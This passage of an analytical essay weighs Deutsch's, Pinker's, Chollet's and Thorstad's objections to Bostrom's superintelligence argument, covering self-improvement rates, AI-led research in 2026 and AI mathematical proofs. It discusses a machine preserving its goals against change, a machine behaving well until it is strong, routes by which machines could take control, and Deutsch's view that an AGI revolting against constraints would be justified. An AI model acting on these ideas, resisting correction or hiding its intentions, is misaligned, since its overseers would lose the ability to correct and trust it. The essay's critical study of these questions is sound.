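*Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch's chapter in the same 2019 collection as Pinker's, starts from the fact that a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough memory and time. Laptops are universal, and Deutsch believes that brains are too. Since he holds that all thinking is computation, he concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", subject only to limits of speed and memory. He argues that technology can remove those differences and that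 people can learn whatever the machines know. He therefore rejects the fear that machines might be to people as people are to insects.

Someone might reply that certain ideas need special hardware. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch discussed the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that some truths are as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answered that the special hardware could only be another computer, so an artificial device could do its job and exchange the same signals with the rest of the brain.

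Deutsch's and Pinker's objections to Bostrom conflict. If Deutsch is right that one mind can master every domain, Pinker is wrong to dismiss artificial general intelligence as a confusion. But if people have only the mental tools that evolution and culture gave them, as Pinker holds, a machine might have important ones that they lack.

The weak point in arguments from universality is that the theory assumes unlimited memory and time. Kelly noticed this, although he was not discussing Deutsch or trying to defend superintelligence. "Yes, all thinking is equivalent if you ignore time," he wrote, but in practice a delay can be fatal.

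A chess player with enough paper could in principle compute whatever a chess program computes by working through every step by hand. An ordinary processor does a billion steps in about a second. At one step a second, without sleeping, the player would need almost 32 years, and so would run out of time in a game before making a move.

The player might also finish the calculation without seeing why the move was good, like Searle following the rule book in his Chinese room. Deutsch's argument requires that people can understand whatever a superintelligence understands, and universality doesn't establish that, since a laptop from 2010 is universal but understands nothing. He therefore relies on a further claim, that people are universal explainers, able to create any explanation there is. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the theory of computation.

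Deutsch's own examples suggest that equality in principle may matter very little in practice. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, the writer Sam Harris (2016) asked him why nobody can explain quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch thought chickens lack the memory, but that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge of how to learn language if surgeons could rearrange the brain finely enough. On this view chimpanzees mainly lack the right software, yet their survival depends on what people decide to do with their forests.

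He also believes that prehistoric people had the same mental potential as people today, but made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If so, one group of universal explainers can have no chance against another in a conflict, even when the two differ only in knowledge.

### A week at a million times human speed

Harris asked Deutsch to suppose that we built minds no cleverer than ours that could think a million times faster. In one week they would do roughly 20,000 years' worth of thinking, and by then they could have drifted a long way from their makers' values.

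Deutsch replied that these minds would have to do 5,000 years of thinking, and then 10,000, before they had done 20,000. At some point, he argued, they would be only a year ahead, and people could adopt their better ideas and argue them out of the worse ones. But at a million times human speed, they would be a year ahead after 32 seconds and 5,000 years ahead in less than two days, too fast for anyone to hold the conversation Deutsch has in mind.

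When Harris objected that all this might happen in minutes or hours, Deutsch gave a better answer. He argued that before anyone has the technology to do it in minutes, people will have the technology to do it in years, and that this "will simply be brain add-on technology", "Which we can use, too." He thinks nobody will jump from human speed to a million times human speed, and that people can upgrade themselves at every stage.

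His argument depends on several conditions for which he offered no evidence. Machine thought would have to speed up gradually, staying at ten or a hundred times human speed long enough for people to respond. Surgeons would need safe implants ready at each stage, and enough people would have to accept them. The implants would also have to speed up human thinking, which is much harder than giving someone quick access to a fast computer.

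Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows how hard it would be for people to keep up with machines by using implants. If an implant does 90% of a person's thinking instantly, the other 10% takes as long as before, so the person thinks only ten times as fast. To make the person think a thousand times as fast, the implant would have to do 99.9% of the thinking, and for a million times as fast, all but a millionth of it. With so little of the thinking left to the person, it would be odd to say that a human being had kept up with the machines.

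So far, AI has advanced ahead of the brain enhancements that Deutsch's argument depends on. Anthropic's essay reports that one of its models could work on tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours, while brain implants are still mostly experimental devices that help paralysed people type, speak or move a cursor. Deutsch could answer that current models are not AGIs in his sense and that people use them as tools, much as they use writing. That is fair, but tools that help people think would not protect them from a machine that can think without human help. Patel also doubted that anyone could expand the brain's speed and memory as easily as Deutsch supposes.

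Harris wondered whether superhuman AI might be easier to build than a way to connect a brain to it, and whether people might even need the AI to design the implants. Deutsch found this implausible but said, in answer to Harris, that no deep principle prevented the nightmare. He distinguished what must be so from what people can achieve "if we play our cards right". His reasons for expecting people to succeed concern the creativity and morality of artificial minds more than computation.

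Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, questioned whether thinking faster would help so much. In a 2015 essay, excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, he described spending an hour reading the news about the Middle East and thinking. He found no solution, and he was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would not have found one either. Such a mind would have done about six weeks of thinking in that hour, which does seem too little to find a solution.

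Norvig added that some problems stay hard however clever the solver is. If a lock has a row of switches, each extra switch doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more switches in the same time. But a machine can beat people without solving such problems perfectly. Chess programs defeat every human player, even though no computer can search every continuation of a game.

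Chollet pointed out that exceptionally intelligent people don't gain exceptional power, and inferred that a superhuman AI wouldn't either. Yudkowsky answered that even the smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but we can't infer from this that people couldn't. Human brains are all similar in size and design, so the differences between people are a poor guide to what a very different brain could do.

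### How fast would it improve?

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) sets out Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion before criticising it. In the model, intelligence improves at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit.

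Optimisation power depends on people while they do the designing. Once a machine does most of the designing, we can simplify by setting optimisation power equal to the machine's intelligence, *I*. The rate of improvement is then *I* divided by recalcitrance. Suppose *I* starts at 1 and is initially growing at a rate of 1 a year.

If recalcitrance stays constant, a machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so its intelligence, *I*, grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence, and *I* grows by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance rises with the square of *I*, the rate of improvement is proportional to 1/*I*, so it falls as the machine improves, and *I* grows with the square root of time.

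| Recalcitrance | *I* after *t* years | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | 1/(1 − *t*) | 11 months | just under 1 year |
| Stays constant | e<sup>*t*</sup> | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Rises with *I* | 1 + *t* | 9 years | 999 years |
| Rises with *I*<sup>2</sup> | √(1 + 2*t*) | 49.5 years | about 500,000 years |

The first row is the case closest to an explosion. Bostrom's own version also counts the people still working on the machine. Thorstad reports that in this version the machine becomes twice as intelligent in 7.5 months and a thousand times as intelligent in 17.9, and that its intelligence becomes infinite at month 18. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model can describe only a limited period. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which similar growth made the world's population infinite by 2026.

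All four curves start at the same speed. After five weeks, *I* is about 1.11 in the first row and 1.09 in the last, a difference too small to detect with almost any measurement of intelligence. So we can't tell from a short burst of rapid progress which row describes our situation.

### Does each improvement get harder?

Chollet first argued for slow progress in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He simulated a scientific field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time with equal amounts of effort to spend, and take the best discoveries still available. On average, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

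Chollet concluded that discoveries become exponentially less valuable, and applied this to an AI that improves itself. If each discovery is worth half as much as the one before, their total value is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2, however quickly the AI makes them. This growth would be slower than the square root in the bottom row of the table, which eventually passes any limit. Chollet thought the AI could make linear progress if it were given exponentially growing resources.

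The simulation doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The second researcher achieves 39% as much as the first, but the third achieves 79% as much as the second, so achievement doesn't fall by a constant factor from one researcher to the next. Chollet chose the random distributions because he had no data. He also admits that progress could be exponential for a while if enough big discoveries remain. That would be enough for Bostrom's case if it lasted until machines were far ahead of people.

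By 2017 Chollet relied more on history. He argued that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although far more people worked on it in the later period. In Bostrom's terms, this would mean that recalcitrance rose as fast as optimisation power, so progress was linear. Chollet expected the same of AI, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he said that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing" but typically not explosive.

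Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent history of science, but he blamed human institutions and didn't expect a single machine to have the same problems. He also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time, despite being a complex system with plenty of bottlenecks. This refutes Chollet's statement that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, but it doesn't show that machine intelligence will.

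Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to wait for their computers, and guessed that progress might become fifty times faster. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if waiting takes up no more than about 2% of research time today. If it takes up 20%, progress would be less than five times faster. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky had measured how much research time is spent waiting.

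Pinker argues that the physical world limits how fast a machine could learn. He writes that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality, "not by running an algorithm faster and faster", and that this testing can go only as fast as events unfold. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that faster thinking alone can produce knowledge. He says no machine could work out how cells age just by reading the existing papers, because biologists haven't yet done the necessary experiments.

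Pinker's objection works well against anyone who expects a superintelligence to cure cancer in an afternoon. It is less effective against an intelligence explosion, because AI experiments run on computers. A researcher testing a new training method doesn't have to wait for mice to age. But training runs can take weeks and use vast numbers of chips, so limited computing power might slow AI research in the way Pinker says the physical world slows other research. In Bostrom's formula, thinking faster would add little optimisation power if the machine spent most of its time waiting for results.

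Thorstad makes the most thorough case for rising recalcitrance. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that hardware faces limits of energy, money and physics, and that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. He argues that a claim as extraordinary as an explosion needs strong evidence, not that an explosion is impossible.

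Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that AI would be easy to improve. Engineers might quickly improve the first software copies of human brains, run AI on better hardware, or train it on a much larger library. Thorstad grants all of these but sees no reason to think the gains would continue long enough for machines to far outthink people. Bostrom also suggested that only a single insight might be missing, which Thorstad regards as restating the hope for rapid progress without supporting it.

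To support the first row of the table, Bostrom used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He asked readers to suppose that this had taken roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

Whether recalcitrance rose or fell depends on the unit of progress. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, which multiplied it by about two million. Effort per doubling rose eighteen-fold, but effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom's formula concerns effort per unit of intelligence. If intelligence rises in proportion to the number of transistors, recalcitrance fell steeply enough for growth faster than exponential, even after Thorstad's correction.

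Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his separate argument that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware improves. Otherwise, he says, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would believe. He also cites a survey that found exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

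Chess and Go support Thorstad's argument less than they seem to, because players' Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither the rating nor the odds is the true measure of intelligence. This is a problem for Thorstad and also for Bostrom, because Bostrom's formula has no definite answer until someone defines a unit of intelligence.

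### AI that does AI research

In 2015 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich listed four things an AI would have to do to start an intelligence explosion: run experiments, discover useful new structure, design new algorithms and computing mechanisms, and give them the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He knew of no system that had done all four. By 2026 AI systems were doing much of the first three inside the companies that make them, under human supervision.

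Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research and development AI performs. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model judged how far AI had automated it. In August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and it at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

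The rise from February to August is striking, although it would be more convincing if someone other than Claude had done the grading. It also measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. If the 26% had taken 26% of the time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

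Claude may also be getting better at deciding what to try next, which is harder to automate than writing code. In Anthropic's tests at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved. A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

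These statements may be compatible. The newspaper describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. AI could help a great deal with each of these tasks while something else, such as the supply of chips, limited the overall pace. Chollet and Thorstad would predict this. But if AI labour has already made Anthropic's research significantly faster, Chollet was wrong to say that brains were never a significant bottleneck.

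Thorstad challenged defenders of the explosion to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. They can now point to the length of tasks that AI can complete on its own, measured by the time the tasks take people. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, found that this length had been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. But AI companies were spending far more on chips and staff during this period, so the faster progress doesn't show that recalcitrance is constant, let alone falling.

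A test of whether AI speeds up its own development would hold the chips and human staff fixed and check whether each new model shortened the time to the next. No company has a reason to run it. The evidence from 2026 shows that machines now supply some of the optimisation power in Bostrom's formula, meaning the effort that goes into improving a system. That was speculation when he wrote it. The same evidence is much weaker on recalcitrance, his term for how hard the system is to improve.

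### The argument without an explosion

Machines could surpass people without an intelligence explosion. Every curve in the table eventually passes any given level, and only a hard ceiling like the one in Chollet's 2012 model would keep machines from passing the human level. Kelly asks why the ceiling couldn't be at the human level. It could, but that would be a remarkable coincidence, because human brains had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts.

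The leading project's advantage shrinks much more. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, one six months behind the other. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the leader is six times as intelligent as its rival when its intelligence reaches 10, and the gap is widening fast. If recalcitrance is constant, the leader is 1.65 times as intelligent at that point, and the ratio doesn't change. If recalcitrance rises with *I*, the leader is only 5% ahead, and if it rises with *I*<sup>2</sup>, only 0.5%. Copying or theft would shrink these leads further. A six-month lead might let one project dominate the world in the first case, but it is hard to see how it could in the last two.

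Convergence is also somewhat weaker, because its dangerous version depends on Advantage. Orthogonality and Misspecification don't depend on how quickly machines improve, so they are unaffected.

Thorstad says that anyone who argues for catastrophe without an intelligence explosion must also explain how machines could take control while people and rival machines have time to react, and how machines without extraordinary powers could do enough damage. He discusses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who relies on more ordinary abilities such as hacking, making money, influencing people and getting access to weapons. Thorstad doubts that these would be enough to defeat humanity permanently, and notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not cause an existential catastrophe.

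That comparison is only partly reassuring. Survivors can rebuild after a nuclear war ends, but machines with bad goals could keep working against any survivors. People could also lose control without one machine dominating all the others. In Christiano's account of failure, they gradually lose it to many systems, without any sudden leap. That account needs its own evidence, since Bostrom's argument for a single dominant machine doesn't support it.

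Slower progress would also give people more chances to study each generation of machines before building the next. But they might learn very little from extra years of good behaviour if a machine's faults could be detected only late.

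## Deutsch on artificial minds as persons

Deutsch's case combines his claim that people could keep up with machines with a theory of creative minds. He published the theory two years before *Superintelligence* in "Creative Blocks", an essay for the online magazine Aeon. The Oxford Martin School (2012) carries an abridged version. According to *Creative blocks*, an online thread that quotes the longer essay, he attributed to Bostrom the fear that a machine might adopt "the theory that the universe should be converted into paper clips". He said that this was not the real problem.

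Deutsch takes his account of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people learn by guessing at explanations and then criticising their guesses, never by deriving theories directly from data. In his 2019 chapter, Deutsch gives the example of someone watching another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. To imitate this, the watcher has to guess what each step is for. Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating can't produce such guesses by itself, because it only uses evidence to adjust the probabilities of theories that someone has already proposed.

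Deutsch holds that anything that can create explanations in this way is a person, whether its brain contains carbon or silicon. He reserves the term AGI for machines with this ability, so every AGI would be a person by definition. He writes in the version from the Oxford Martin School that depriving a running AGI of its computer would be murder, or at least false imprisonment or slavery.

### Goals as ideas

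Deutsch writes that objectives "are ideas like any others", and that a creative mind invents and improves them as it goes along. Every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, he says, has come from narrowing the moves they consider to those likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide in mid-game to play the most interesting continuation instead, or invent a new game, or refuse to play. A chess program can't consider any of these options, and Deutsch thinks this inability is what lets it play chess.

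Deutsch infers that engineers can't create an AGI by training a program to meet an objective they set. He thinks they would have to leave the program free to consider any idea, including ideas about what is worth doing.

In the interview with Harris, Deutsch applied this to the paperclip story, which he said assumes that a mind has a deepest value by which it judges everything else and which nothing in the mind can change. He thinks "this whole picture is wrong". He regards morality as a kind of knowledge, which people improve by correcting errors in the morality they started with, and he thinks any part of it can be corrected.

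Deutsch sometimes suggests that this rules out a creative mind permanently devoted to paperclips. In the 2019 chapter he draws the weaker conclusion that forcing a person's creativity into "a monomaniacal channel" makes that person worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. If only the weaker conclusion holds, someone might build a paperclip maximiser, but people could hope to outwit it.

Unlike Searle's objection, Deutsch's contradicts one of Bostrom's premises, Orthogonality. Bostrom needs it to be possible for a highly intelligent machine to have an arbitrary final goal and keep it, because a machine that lost interest in paperclips after a week's reflection would be much less dangerous than one that never did. Deutsch denies that a machine with the highest levels of intelligence can have a goal that stays fixed.

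Bostrom answers with his argument about goal preservation. Suppose a machine's goal is to make paperclips, and it expects to make a trillion if it keeps that goal but only a thousand if it comes to prefer poetry. It then has a reason to avoid arguments that might change its goal, or to keep a copy of the goal and restore it after any change.

Deutsch can reply that this assumes the machine has a standard that ranks every future and is immune to criticism, which he denies. People sometimes revise their standards as well as their opinions. He told Harris that early scientists overthrew the authority of tradition by appealing to the authority of observation, and that relying on observation as an authority was also mistaken, though it was a wonderful defence against tradition.

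Bostrom's argument explains why a machine with a fixed final goal would keep it, but not why a very intelligent machine would have one. Deutsch describes a kind of mind that has no fixed goal, but does not establish that engineers couldn't build a capable machine of another kind. This second gap is more serious, because Orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. A single design that was endlessly inventive about means but never reconsidered its final goal would refute Deutsch.

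Deutsch's evidence that such a design would fail is the long stagnation of prehistory. But the cultures he blames for it suppressed new ideas about means as well as ends. People who grow up dreading novelty are a poor model for a machine that may try anything that leads to more paperclips. Deutsch also writes, in the Oxford Martin School version, that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm by turning to evil. So he accepts that great creativity and terrible goals can coexist for long enough to matter.

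### Parachutes and celibacy

Human minds are an obvious test of both arguments, and Deutsch and Harris discussed several examples. People have an inborn fear of heights, yet some go parachuting. Deutsch said they turn the fear into a pleasure because they know the parachute will probably save them. Others decide to be celibate. Harris added that no man spends all his time donating to a sperm bank, although his genes should make that the most desirable thing to do.

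Celibacy is a better example than parachuting, Deutsch's favourite, because a fixed desire to stay alive and have fun would explain parachuting just as well as a revised goal would. The parachute removes most of the danger of falling, and without it the jumper would stay in the plane.

A monk who gives up sex for his faith is harder for Bostrom to explain, because an ideal he learned from other people overrides a desire he was born with. Someone could reply that the monk is really pursuing something he has always wanted, such as approval or a place in heaven, but this explains very little, because anyone can invent a hidden permanent goal to fit any behaviour.

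Human beings are decent evidence that a highly capable mind can function without a fixed final goal. They don't show that every such mind must lack one, and people protect some of their goals much as Bostrom predicts. For example, most parents would refuse a pill that made them happier but indifferent to their children, because they can foresee what would happen to the children.

Harris's sperm bank example also supports Bostrom, though neither speaker mentioned this. Natural selection rewarded reproduction for hundreds of millions of years, yet it produced humans, who use contraception. If selection can produce minds with goals so different from what it rewarded, engineers who train machines should worry about the goals they instil, as Misspecification implies.

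Revisable goals would not be very comforting, because a mind that could reason its way out of making paperclips could also stop caring about people in the same way. Deutsch says that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state, without running it, "what it won't eventually think". If he is right, an AGI's makers could learn little about its later goals by testing it first, and Late detection is true for a reason Bostrom didn't give.

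### Raising a machine

Deutsch's remedy is to give an AGI a good upbringing, as one would a child. It should grow up as a full member of an open society, with the same rights as a human being. He compares fears about rogue AGIs to the fears that adults have always had about rebellious teenagers. He thinks shackling an AGI's thoughts would be slavery and would very likely cause a slave revolt, "And quite rightly so", as he told Harris. He also called the idea that AIs are more dangerous than humans "racist".

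Other philosophers have reached part of this moral conclusion without Deutsch's theory of creativity. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales holds that we have reasons not to impair autonomy, and that these reasons settle what we ought to do if all else is equal. Deutsch would not add that qualification, but it matters here because all else is not equal if human survival is at stake.

An anonymous follower of Deutsch later argued to Häggström that giving a machine our values enslaves it. Häggström (2022), in the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, replied that by this reasoning parents who successfully teach their children to share their values enslave them too. The follower answered that the wrong lies in denying freedom of thought and choice to any general intelligence, whether child or machine. Häggström saw no such denial. He said that a goal is automatically one's own once one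 has it, and that his own goals came from his genes, upbringing and everything else that had happened to him. He was perfectly happy with them, and expected machines to be similarly content with theirs.

Häggström's reply works better against the prediction of a revolt than against the moral charge. Slaves rebel because they want things their masters forbid. If engineers built a machine that wanted only what they intended, it would have nothing to rebel about, even if they had wronged it by making it that way. Deutsch can answer that the machine's wants would change as it thought about them. But a free AGI's wants could change too, and he expects some free AGIs to become criminals and "enemies of civilization", as some humans do.

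Children are also born with evolved likes and aversions, most of which they share with their parents. Deutsch agrees that morality begins with inborn ideas. A machine would begin with whatever its makers had built in, on purpose or by accident, so the same upbringing might leave it with quite different values.

Equal rights would also be awkward to apply to people who can copy themselves. In the version from the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch asks, but doesn't answer, what would happen if a rogue programmer created billions of AGIs, and whether they would all get the vote. An AGI that doubled its numbers every day would outnumber humanity in 33 days. In 2019 he pointed out that copies would have to share their hardware, so each new copy would leave less for the others. He also thought that courts could deter a criminal AGI with fines, which would reduce its access to physical resources. But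 a fine works only if the court can force the offender to pay, and Bostrom's Advantage premise raises the question of whether any court could do that to the first superintelligence.

### What Deutsch conceded to Harris

Late in their discussion of AI, Deutsch told Harris that an AGI's morality would have to begin as ours, because "We have no culture other than ours". Harris asked whether people couldn't build a paperclip maximiser if they were stupid enough to try. Deutsch replied that our culture's ways of correcting errors should prevent this, but "they're not perfect, and it could happen". When Harris asked whether he meant that some deep principle of computation or knowledge prevents us from building the nightmare scenario, Deutsch said "No" and added, "As I said, we have done that before."

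His answer changes what the objection can show. If a creative mind with fixed goals were impossible, Orthogonality would be false and nobody would need to worry about paperclip maximisers. But if people could build one by mistake, the only protection is a culture that notices and corrects the mistake. Bostrom could agree with everything Deutsch told Harris about this: that he found it plausible that people would keep civilisation stable and plausible that they would fail, and that the fear of failure was "very rational".

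Perhaps Deutsch meant that people could build a paperclip maximiser only if it were not creative, which would be consistent with his theory of creative minds. But he would then be admitting that a machine could cause a catastrophe without being a person.

Error correction has a good record. When an airliner crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers change the other planes. This works because most passengers were not on the plane that crashed. Bostrom's argument concerns a first failure that leaves nobody able to try again, and a machine that gives no warning because it behaves well until it is strong. Deutsch recognised the general problem when he said that knowledge "need only be misused once to end the whole project of humanity". He thinks that rapid progress makes civilisation better at catching mistakes in time, but he gave Harris no reason to believe that people could survive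 this particular mistake.

Deutsch's reason for doubting that a superintelligence would take our atoms was that the universe has plenty. But earlier in the same interview he had pointed out that the speed of light prevents anyone from reaching the nearest star within a year. A machine that needed atoms quickly would start with those nearby, and the supply elsewhere would not stop it from removing people who might interfere.

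### Häggström and Deutsch's followers

Häggström had already answered Deutsch in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*. He was responding to a passage in Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which concludes that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal". Häggström assumed for the sake of argument that human understanding has the unlimited reach Deutsch claims for it. But he wrote that people still have plenty of shortcomings now, so the theory doesn't rule out robots that could exterminate them. He thought a difference in military power would certainly make the two sides unequal in one important sense.

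In the comments he said more bluntly that being a universal explainer no more protects humanity from an army of robots than it protects him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players in history.

The follower objected that Deutsch had never said humanity couldn't lose, and the conversation with Harris confirms this. But the objection supports Häggström's point, because two sides can be equal in what they could eventually understand while one wipes out the other. If Deutsch is claiming only that kind of equality, his claim doesn't contradict Bostrom's conclusion.

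The follower also relied on Elliot Temple, a writer who defends Popper's and Deutsch's ideas. Temple argues that human minds are universal, so an AGI will at best be universal too, and "won't dramatically outthink us". Another passage the follower quoted compares an AGI running on a processor a thousand times as powerful as a brain to a thousand people working on a problem. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a thousand such processors would amount to a million people who, unlike the staff of any real organisation, might all want the same thing.

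Temple also argues that AI safety research is a bet that Popper was wrong about how knowledge grows, and that if Popper was right, many people are wasting their careers and frightening the public for nothing. Häggström called Temple a "poorly informed critic" and said that people working on AI safety had better things to do than answer him. The follower reasonably complained that this was not an argument. But Temple's argument also has a gap. If Popper was right, people may be trying to build and control an AGI in the wrong way, but it doesn't follow that an AGI built the right way would be safe.

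### Machines that are not persons

Deutsch's claims about revisable goals apply only to universal explainers. He thinks that existing AI systems are not universal explainers and that their goals are fixed. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Siskin summarizes a talk Deutsch gave at Cambridge, including the claim that an AI, as a computer program, is the *opposite* of an AGI. So Deutsch's theory gives no reason to expect that a powerful but ordinary AI would revise its goal. He needs some other reason to believe that such an AI couldn't be dangerous.

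Patel asked Deutsch whether a program trained on financial history and told to make a trillion dollars on the stock market would be very powerful, even though it wouldn't be an AGI. Deutsch said that the value would lie in the person's idea for finding trades that nobody else had noticed, and the program would only carry it out. Patel replied that the program that mastered Go had started almost as a blank network, so it seemed fair to say that such a program had worked out its own moves. Deutsch accepted this for chess, but not for the economy, where he thinks most value comes from new ideas. He said that an AGI could have thought of the smartphone, but "no AI could".

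Deutsch may be right about who deserves the credit for a fortune, but that matters much less to Bostrom's argument, because a program that drained the world's markets would be a disaster whoever had the original idea. Deutsch's reply also depends on a prediction that such programs will always need a person to supply new ideas.

Deutsch gave Patel the example of a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest, finding its way round trees that no wolf has seen before. He attributes this to an extraordinarily sophisticated program in the wolf's genes, not to creativity. By his own account, then, something that has never created an explanation can pursue a goal through unfamiliar surroundings and endanger another creature.

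A defender of Deutsch would say that people invented spears and fences to deal with wolves, and wolves could not invent an answer. If machines without creativity were equally helpless against human ingenuity, Deutsch's position would hold up. His example of this helplessness is a dog stuck in a bush, which has no concept of making matters temporarily worse in order to get out. But chess programs do something similar when they sacrifice a piece to win later, so not every machine that isn't a person has the dog's limitation.

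### The mathematics of 2026

Whether people could always out-invent such machines has become easier to investigate, because AI systems have begun to solve famous problems in mathematics. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later that day, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The statement, conjectured by Leslie Valiant, concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. A circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant of an *n* × *n* grid in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The new proofs establish that no such circuit exists for the permanent. Since the late 1970s, researchers had regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for the more famous question of whether P = NP.

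The next day OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the work of multiplying two large *n* × *n* grids of numbers grows roughly as *n*<sup>9/4</sup>. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He was even more surprised that an AI could prove it was higher, since he had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

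Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that the exponent is below 3, and OpenAI proved on 6 October 2026 that it is at most 9/4. The November proof showed that it is exactly 9/4, which settled what Aaronson calls a "central mystery of algorithms".

These proofs are hard to describe as remixing what people already knew, but Deutsch has a more demanding idea of creativity. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a September 2025 event at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test to him. Altman asked him to suppose that a future GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, which has eluded physicists for a century, and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true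 general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Human thinking, he said, "is primarily about choosing motivations", not turning them into actions.

The November results don't pass this test, because people had posed the problems, some of them long ago, and a person or a company had decided they were worth solving. For example, Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove the hypothesis, but Bernhard Riemann had written in 1859 that one would wish for a proof.

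A proof can also show that something is true without giving much idea why. The 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She at first found the AI's proof almost unreadable without help from an AI, and called its central construction "some alien craziness". Deutsch could fairly say that the proof was not yet a good explanation.

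But the same proof counts against Deutsch, because Moshkovitz also said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". Proposing an object that nobody had thought of and then checking whether it works looks a lot like conjecture and criticism. And the proof came from the kind of system that Deutsch thought could only narrow down its options.

Experts disagree about how much creativity to see in such work. In January 2026 Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, drew a distinction close to Deutsch's in *LLMs can't jump*, arguing that AI was rapidly mastering formal proof but lacked a mechanism for inventing explanatory hypotheses, such as the ones that led Einstein to general relativity. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, however, praised the "creative problem solving" of Anthropic's Claude after it solved a problem he had been working on for weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). *No, AI Doesn't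 Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay about some earlier results, says that none of them required an extensive new theory, but that choosing the right direction and noticing an unexpected connection are also forms of creativity.

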